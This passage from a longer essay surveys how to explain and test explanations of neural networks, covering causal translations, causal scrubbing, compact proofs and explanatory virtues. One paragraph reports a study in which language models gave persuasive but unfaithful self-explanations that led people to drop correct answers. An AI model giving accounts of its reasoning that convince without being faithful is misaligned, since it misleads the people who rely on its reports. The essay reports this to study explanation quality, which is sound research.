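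In 2024, Feng and colleagues got closer to reading whole propositions. They trained one probe to find people's names in a model's activations, another to find countries, and a third to match the names to the countries. Together, the probes could produce propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". But researchers have to choose the kinds of proposition in advance, and Chalmers points out that probes don't obviously extend to goals. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) suggests another first step towards Chalmers's aim, based on a formal theory of reasons.

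Interventions can test how a model uses a state, but Chalmers notes that on the most popular theories of representation, what the state represents also depends on the system's surroundings. Putnam imagined a planet where the clear liquid in the rivers isn't H₂O. Someone there could be internally identical to a person on Earth, but her thoughts about "water" would be about a different substance. If that is right, we can't always determine what a network's beliefs are about by translating its internal operations.

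Chalmers defines attitudes broadly enough that they don't require a mind. On this definition, a thermostat represents the room as being at 60 degrees and has the goal of reaching 70. This avoids the objection that AI systems have no minds and so can't believe or want anything. But it also means that a thought log need not contain reasons in Graff's sense, because the thermostat has the goal of reaching 70 degrees without regarding it as a good temperature.

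Chalmers doesn't think explanations by attitudes, such as beliefs and goals, should replace other explanations, and he accepts that an algorithm will often predict behaviour better. The case for such explanations is that they are easier to understand and reveal patterns that a more detailed account would miss, much as Putnam said of the peg's size and shape. If interventions on a model's beliefs and goals changed its behaviour as expected, those beliefs and goals could be the variables of a causal translation, and explaining behaviour by them would be a way of giving one.

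### Rules that people can read but not understand

An explanation can also fall short because of what its audience knows. In 2018, Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas distinguished two problems with decisions made by machine learning. A system is inscrutable if people can't read its rules, perhaps because they are too numerous or interact in complicated ways. It is non-intuitive if people can read a rule but can't see why it should hold. A causal translation mainly remedies inscrutability.

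Zerilli illustrates the second problem with a medical example. A system learns a rule that patients with asthma are more likely than others to recover from pneumonia. Anyone can read this rule, but it seems absurd until one learns that hospitals treat such patients more aggressively. That fact is about hospitals, so no study of the system's internal operations would have revealed it. Sometimes nobody can find such a fact, and reviewers may then know exactly what a system relies on and still be unable to judge its recommendation.

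Oh and Jin distinguish between explaining a network and explaining what it predicts. A translation can correctly show that the system predicted a good recovery partly because the patient had asthma, but a doctor also wants to know why patients with asthma recover more often.

### Explanation in a clinic

Pafla and colleagues, who warned that people can mistake their own labels for a model's concepts, also argue, more radically, that explainability is something people achieve in using a system, not a property of the system itself. They achieve it when the system gives them stable ways to check what it is doing, predict the effects of a change, and fix problems.

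They imagine a clinic that decides which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. A patient gets 1 point for an abnormal heart trace, 1 for a raised level of troponin (a sign of heart damage) and half a point for being over 65, and loses 1 if the pain clearly has another cause. Patients with at least 2 points see the specialist that day. A nurse scores a patient over 65 with an abnormal trace at 1.5. When a blood test shows raised troponin, the score rises to 2.5. Asked why the patient is being sent to the specialist, the nurse cites the trace and the troponin. The nurse is right to leave out age, since the patient would have had 2 points without it.

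The clinic later adds a chatbot. A doctor asks it what would happen if only the troponin result changed to normal. It replies that this depends on the overall picture, and that it would still lean towards sending the patient to the specialist. Its answers sound sensible, but they don't give a definite effect that the staff could check.

This is a good reason to prefer the score, but it doesn't show that explanations lie outside the system. The score is itself a causal model, with a rule for how each fact changes the result. It explains the decisions well because it is short, uses the staff's terms, and is exactly what the system computes.

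In their other example, the screen in a waiting room stops calling tickets in order. An AI assistant displays a notice that more urgent cases take priority and lists the factors behind its choices, but the patients keep arguing. They all sit down again after a clerk announces that there has been a bus accident, that the next two calls will be for emergencies, and that the screen will then return to ticket number 10. Pafla and colleagues conclude that a public account of what was happening and what would happen next restored the queue, rather than access to the assistant's internal reasons.

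But the patients wanted to know whether their tickets still counted, and the assistant was telling them why it had chosen particular people. Its answer might still be useful to someone who had asked about those choices. The clerk's announcement would have calmed the room even if she had invented the accident, so restoring order isn't enough to make an explanation correct.

Pafla and colleagues limit their argument mainly to people using chatbots in everyday work, and accept that experts can use accounts of a system's internals to find and fix faults. They also point out that people in a real workplace may discover only as they work which variables and what-if questions matter, whereas a causal model needs them from the start.

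### The same truth for different listeners

A less radical approach is to include the audience in the definition of a good explanation. A counterfactual explanation cites a fact that made a difference to the outcome. Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026) start from this idea in *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, but argue that a definition must also consider how strongly the listener already believes each fact the explanation could mention.

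Suppose a bank would have given a woman a loan if she had either earned more or had no record of an old unpaid debt. Both explanations are true, but telling her about the debt is more helpful because she knows her income is low and thinks the bank has forgotten the debt. Her brother knows about the debt but not her salary, so he would learn more from hearing about her income. Mahon and colleagues use their definition to examine why the outputs of language models are difficult to explain. One likely difficulty is that a developer rarely knows what each user already believes about the model.

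A mechanist can accept all of this and reply that the audience affects how to tell an explanation, not whether it is true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure faithfulness by comparing an account with the network, so the result doesn't depend on the audience. We could tell a child that the network that adds modulo 113 counts round a clock face, and tell a mathematician that it combines cosines and sines at five frequencies. The child's version leaves a lot out, but it is still broadly true. Saying that the network looks up each answer in a table would be even simpler, but it would be false of the fully trained network, even if it satisfied the child.

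The reply needs qualifying, because causal translations are supposed to be in terms that people can follow. Whether a true account succeeds as a translation therefore depends partly on its audience. An account with billions of parts might be perfectly faithful and explain nothing to anyone. The audience also chooses the question, as the patients in the waiting room did. But once the question is settled, the correct answer doesn't depend on what the listener finds convincing.

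There is experimental evidence that an explanation can convince people without being faithful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether language models could explain their own decisions by editing a text so that the decision would change. Larger models were better at finding edits that changed their decisions. When the prompt guided the models with a rationale, their edits became smaller and closer to the evidence people would pick out, but less faithful to what the models did. Pafla and colleagues cite studies in which this kind of mismatch did harm, because people sometimes abandoned a correct answer after seeing a persuasive explanation for a wrong one.

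## How can one test whether a translation explains?

Convincing people is not enough to show that a translation explains a system's behaviour, and neither is perfect interchange-intervention accuracy. Researchers and philosophers have therefore proposed other tests, which measure quite different things.

### Predicting what nobody has observed

Geiger and colleagues think a good translation should predict behaviour that nobody has seen. People have usually observed only a small sample of what a system does, and want to know what it will do elsewhere or after further training. The task may also be vague. For example, nobody can list every text that would count as a good summary.

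Suppose a child succeeds at the same-or-different task with shapes and faces, and we explain her success by saying she follows the three-gate algorithm. Suppose she can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. We should then expect her to succeed with a pair of shapes and a pair of arrows, because only the things she has to compare have changed. If she failed, Geiger and colleagues would conclude that the part of her mind that compared the faces didn't represent sameness in general.

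The prediction relies on the child herself treating the arrows as she treated the faces. Similarly, a network has to put the right value in the right place when it receives a new input. Geiger and colleagues expect this to happen only with variables native to the system. They offer no independent way to recognise such variables, though they think linear maps may be a partial guide. In practice, researchers have to test whether a variable is native by using it to make predictions.

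Huang, Tao and colleagues did this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025). They located causal variables using ordinary prompts, then altered the prompts and tried to predict which answers the model would get wrong. In one of their five tasks, the model has to say whether an item costs between two given amounts. In another, it has to pick the right name in sentences like the one about Juana, Kristi and the mango.

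Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, adapts the interchange intervention. The algorithm for the name task has a variable for whether the answer is the first name or the second. Suppose the first name is the right answer in a new sentence. The researchers copy the variable's activations from that sentence into several familiar sentences that the model has already answered correctly. The model should now complete each familiar sentence with that sentence's own first name. If it mostly does, it has probably computed the variable properly for the new sentence, so the method predicts that its answer to the new sentence is right.

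Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. The altered prompts used lira instead of dollars, or names from another language.

| Method | Prices in dollars | Prices in lira | Usual names | Names from another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence in its answer | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.935 | 0.767 |
| Probe at the end of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 | 0.822 | 0.607 |
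| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

The probe was the best of these methods for prices in dollars, but it was much less successful when the currency changed. Counterfactual simulation came first in eight of the ten altered versions of the tasks. This is good evidence that the variables are part of how the model works and aren't just products of the search for them. Huang and colleagues didn't retrain the model, so they didn't test predictions about further training.

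Good predictions can also come from a very incomplete explanation. One task was a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from abstract algebra to international law. The researchers had an account of how the model selects an option, but not of how it answers questions about law. Counterfactual simulation still scored 0.810 when they added a distracting passage, compared with 0.770 for the model's confidence. The confidence score explains nothing, but it reached 0.935 on the usual names. A translation that predicts new behaviour may therefore explain only the last step of that behaviour, or none of it.

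Conversely, some variables in early layers did very well on swaps but poorly predicted whether the model would answer correctly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not it then answers correctly. Given two alignments with similar interchange-intervention accuracy, they would prefer the one that better predicts correctness.

### Replacing what shouldn't matter

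An interchange intervention usually changes something that should matter, to see whether the output changes as predicted, whereas causal scrubbing checks that the behaviour stays the same when whatever an account treats as irrelevant is changed. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues present causal scrubbing in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* as a way to test claims about what information each part of a model holds and how the model combines it.

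In the hand-built network for the same-or-different task, H1 and H2 together show whether the first pair matches. If that is all they contribute, replacing their activations with those from any other input whose first pair has the same relation should not change the answer. For example, their activations on (1,0,0,1) are 1 and 0. When these are replaced with 0 and 1, from an input that begins (0,1), the answer is still yes.

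Suppose someone claims that H1 does this job alone and H2 is irrelevant. If so, replacing H2's activation with its value on any other input should not change the answer. On (1,1,0,0), where both pairs match, every hidden unit is 0 and the answer is yes. Giving H2 the value 1 from another input raises the output to 0.01, which changes the answer to no, so the claim is false.

With larger models, researchers make many such replacements together and measure the average effect. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* applies the method to how a small language model continues repeated patterns and how another model classifies sequences of parentheses. The result is often a percentage of "loss recovered", where 100 means the model's average loss is unchanged and 0 means it has risen to a chosen baseline.

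As ronakrm points out in a commentary on the method, that single number can mislead, partly because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose a model's loss is 1 on questions and 3 on statements, with equal numbers of each. If the replacements swapped these two losses, the average would still be 2. The loss recovered would be 100 per cent, even though the model's behaviour had changed on both kinds of input.

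Causal scrubbing also can't rule out an account that treats every detail of every activation as relevant, because such an account leaves nothing to replace and so passes perfectly. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* addresses part of this problem by testing whether six published circuits preserve the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in them, and whether they are minimal. A circuit with unnecessary parts should fail the minimality test, but a minimal circuit may still be one that nobody understands.

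Even an informative account can pass a test that it should fail. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that compute the result of shuffling five objects one way and then another. Two earlier teams had given rival accounts of such networks, and one had supported its account with interventions. Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network that this account could not fit, and the results still favoured the account. They concluded that interventions can provide strong evidence against an account but weaker evidence for it.

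### Making the network easier to check

If researchers understand a network, they should be able to check its performance without running every input. Suppose a network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 99 and must output the larger. Someone who knows nothing about how it works has to run all 10,000 pairs to be sure of its accuracy. Suppose researchers then discover that it gives each number a score, regardless of the other number, and outputs whichever number has the higher score. They can calculate the 100 scores and make 99 comparisons to check that each is higher than the one before. If it is, they have proved that the network gets all 10,000 pairs right.

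Real networks also do things that an account leaves out. Suppose each score is 1 higher than the one before, but another part of the network can shift the difference between two scores by up to 2.5 in either direction. Researchers who don't understand this part have to assume that the shift is always as harmful as it can be. They can then guarantee the right answer only if the numbers are equal or differ by at least 3. This excludes 394 pairs, so they can prove only that accuracy is at least 96.06 per cent. If the shift could be as large as 50.5, the guarantee would fall to 25.5 per cent, even if the network never made a mistake.

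Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose judging accounts in this way. A better account should allow a shorter proof, a higher guarantee, or both. They trained 151 tiny transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, which gives about 16.8 million possible inputs. These transformers give roughly 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number just below it, then copy the numbers they attend to. The table shows average results for some of their 102 proof strategies.

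| What the proof uses | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: run every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| The network's division into separate paths | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| More of the account, including which parts barely vary | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without using which parts barely vary | About 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two proofs take about the same number of operations, but using the fact that some parts of the calculation barely vary doubles the guarantee. Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that matched the account more closely.

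This test distinguished between accounts of the shuffling networks that interventions had not distinguished. Wu and colleagues turned one of the earlier accounts into a proof, but its lower bound on accuracy was 0 per cent for all 100 networks they trained. A proof based on their own account, which combines elements of both earlier ones, guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to run every input. For many of the networks without a useful guarantee, the failed proofs helped them find specific ways in which the weights departed from their account.

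However, Wu and colleagues warn against reading too much into a failure, because the account may be partly right or the researchers may have made a more pessimistic assumption than necessary. A high guarantee is strong evidence for an account, but a useless one is only weak evidence against it. They found roughly the opposite for interventions.

Proofs can also reveal when researchers have only recorded what a component does. Earlier work on modular addition described the hidden units' output by running every input. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) say this gives no understanding of how the units work. They found that the units approximate the area under a curve by adding up rectangles. This let them prove an upper limit on the approximation's error without trying every pair of inputs. The work required grows with the number of units plus the number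 of possible answers.

Nobody has yet made the method work for a whole language model. Unexplained errors are the main obstacle, because a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. In the networks that find the largest number, this assumption could make the worst-case error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how researchers could, in principle, generate proofs automatically. It uses a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with one set of features. But even for a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the resulting proof gives useful guarantees only for some individual layers, not for the whole model.

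A short proof isn't the same as an explanation either. Similarly, Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is shorter than the original but not obviously easier to understand. The test can also undervalue correct explanations of untidy networks. If a network has memorised a table of random answers, there may be no quicker way to check it than to go through the table, yet "it looks up the answer in a table" could correctly explain how it works.

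### Marks of a good explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also ask how to choose between two competing explanations when both are of the right kind. They list "explanatory virtues", properties that philosophers have treated as signs of truth. They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important for this choice.

An explanation is fruitful if it succeeds with data that researchers didn't have when they formed it, so the study of altered prompts tested fruitfulness. Researchers can measure simplicity by the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These measures can disagree, since a table with a million entries might count as one thing but need a very long description.

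An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would improve the balance between its accuracy and its complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi express this as a local maximum of

log(accuracy) − complexity.

Accuracy here means the probability that the explanation assigns to the observed data. An explanation that needs a new exception for every surprising result does badly.

Another virtue is co-explanation, which means accounting for several observations together. Suppose a network makes ten mistakes. On one account, each mistake had a probability of one half, independently of the others, so the probability of all ten was 1 in 1,024. On a second account, a single fault had a one-half chance of being present and would produce all ten. Each mistake alone is equally likely on both accounts, but all ten together are 512 times as likely on the second. In the formula that Ayonrinde and Jaburi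 use, the second account therefore has a co-explanation score of log 512, or 9 bits.

They grade clustering of inputs or activations, sparse autoencoders, circuits, and compact proofs by how well each method takes account of the virtues. All four do well on falsifiability, and none does well on unification, the ability to connect many different observations. Circuits do badly on fruitfulness. Sparse autoencoders get only a middling grade for being hard to vary, partly because some of the features they find have little effect on the model's output, so researchers could change those features without making the account fit any worse. Compact proofs get a middling grade for appealing to general laws, and the other three methods score lower.

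The list of virtues is useful for spotting what a method neglects, but it doesn't settle every choice, because the virtues can conflict, as accuracy and simplicity often do, and there is no agreed way to weigh them. Simplicity is also a questionable sign of truth in this field. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that networks learn and generalise according to principles of compression, which would make short accounts more likely to match what a network has learned. But Claude adds two numbers by several partial methods, so the simplest account of its arithmetic would be false.

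### Testable claims and useful ones

In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) argue that the outputs of explainable-AI methods can lead to scientific understanding when scientists use them in a suitable research process, which requires making the outputs testable. An image with certain areas highlighted, for instance, is neither true nor false, so researchers must first turn it into a claim, such as that the network classifies cells by the shape of their nuclei. They can then test the claim by altering the nuclei and seeing whether the classification changes. Testability is a modest requirement, since many false claims are also testable.

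Others want explanations to be useful. Aghzal and colleagues use "explain" to cover both understanding a model's internals and being able to use that understanding to improve its performance. They cite Orgad and colleagues, who argued in 2026 that mechanistic interpretability lacks criteria based on whether people can act on its findings, and that few of those findings had led to concrete improvements in performance.

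Aghzal and colleagues' own results show why it is better to keep the two meanings apart, since the researchers could correct most of the web agent's invented actions without fully explaining them. It is still reasonable to expect a field as a whole to produce useful explanations. If researchers explained hundreds of networks and nobody could use the explanations to predict, repair or improve anything, that would be a reason to doubt the explanations.

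It is hard to know whether this is happening. *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* (Srinivas, 2026) describes a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Srinivas and co-authors used a language model to survey papers on explainability at three leading conferences. Most of the papers proposed new methods, and very few considered applications, evaluations or definitions. Srinivas and co-authors also surveyed researchers, who were somewhat optimistic about these tools but had no way to measure their benefits. They urge the field to work on definitions, properties, evaluations and applications before producing more methods.

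Srinivas hopes that explainability will eventually have a shared challenge like ImageNet, the image-classification contest that became the measure of progress in computer vision. But ImageNet's pictures came with labels, so researchers could check a system's answers. Nobody has a set of correct explanations for the behaviour of a large language model. Researchers can test explanation methods on small networks built to run known algorithms, but a method that works there may fail on a network that learned from ordinary text.

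### Perfect control without prediction

Imagine researchers study a language model on 1,000 sentences in which one person gives something to another. They propose an algorithm for choosing the recipient's name. They also provide a map that lists, for each sentence, which activations to set to carry out any intervention on the algorithm. Every intervention has exactly the effect the algorithm predicts. But the map has no entries for other sentences, so nobody can use the account to predict anything about them.

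This account would score perfectly on interchange interventions. It would also pass causal scrubbing if the researchers made the replacements in the map's own variables. It is testable, because one unexpected effect would have refuted it. It is also useful to anyone who wants to control the model's answers to these sentences.

But the account can't pass a test like the one with altered prompts, because it makes no predictions about new sentences. It also can't support a compact proof, since checking every entry in the map would take at least as long as running the model on all 1,000 sentences. And it is easy to vary, because someone could replace the algorithm with a rival, rewrite the list to match, and get the same perfect control.

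The last two failures don't depend on new inputs. If the model were never going to receive any other sentences, it would no longer matter that the account doesn't cover them. But the account would still be no shorter than a list of the model's answers, and a rival algorithm would still fit just as well.
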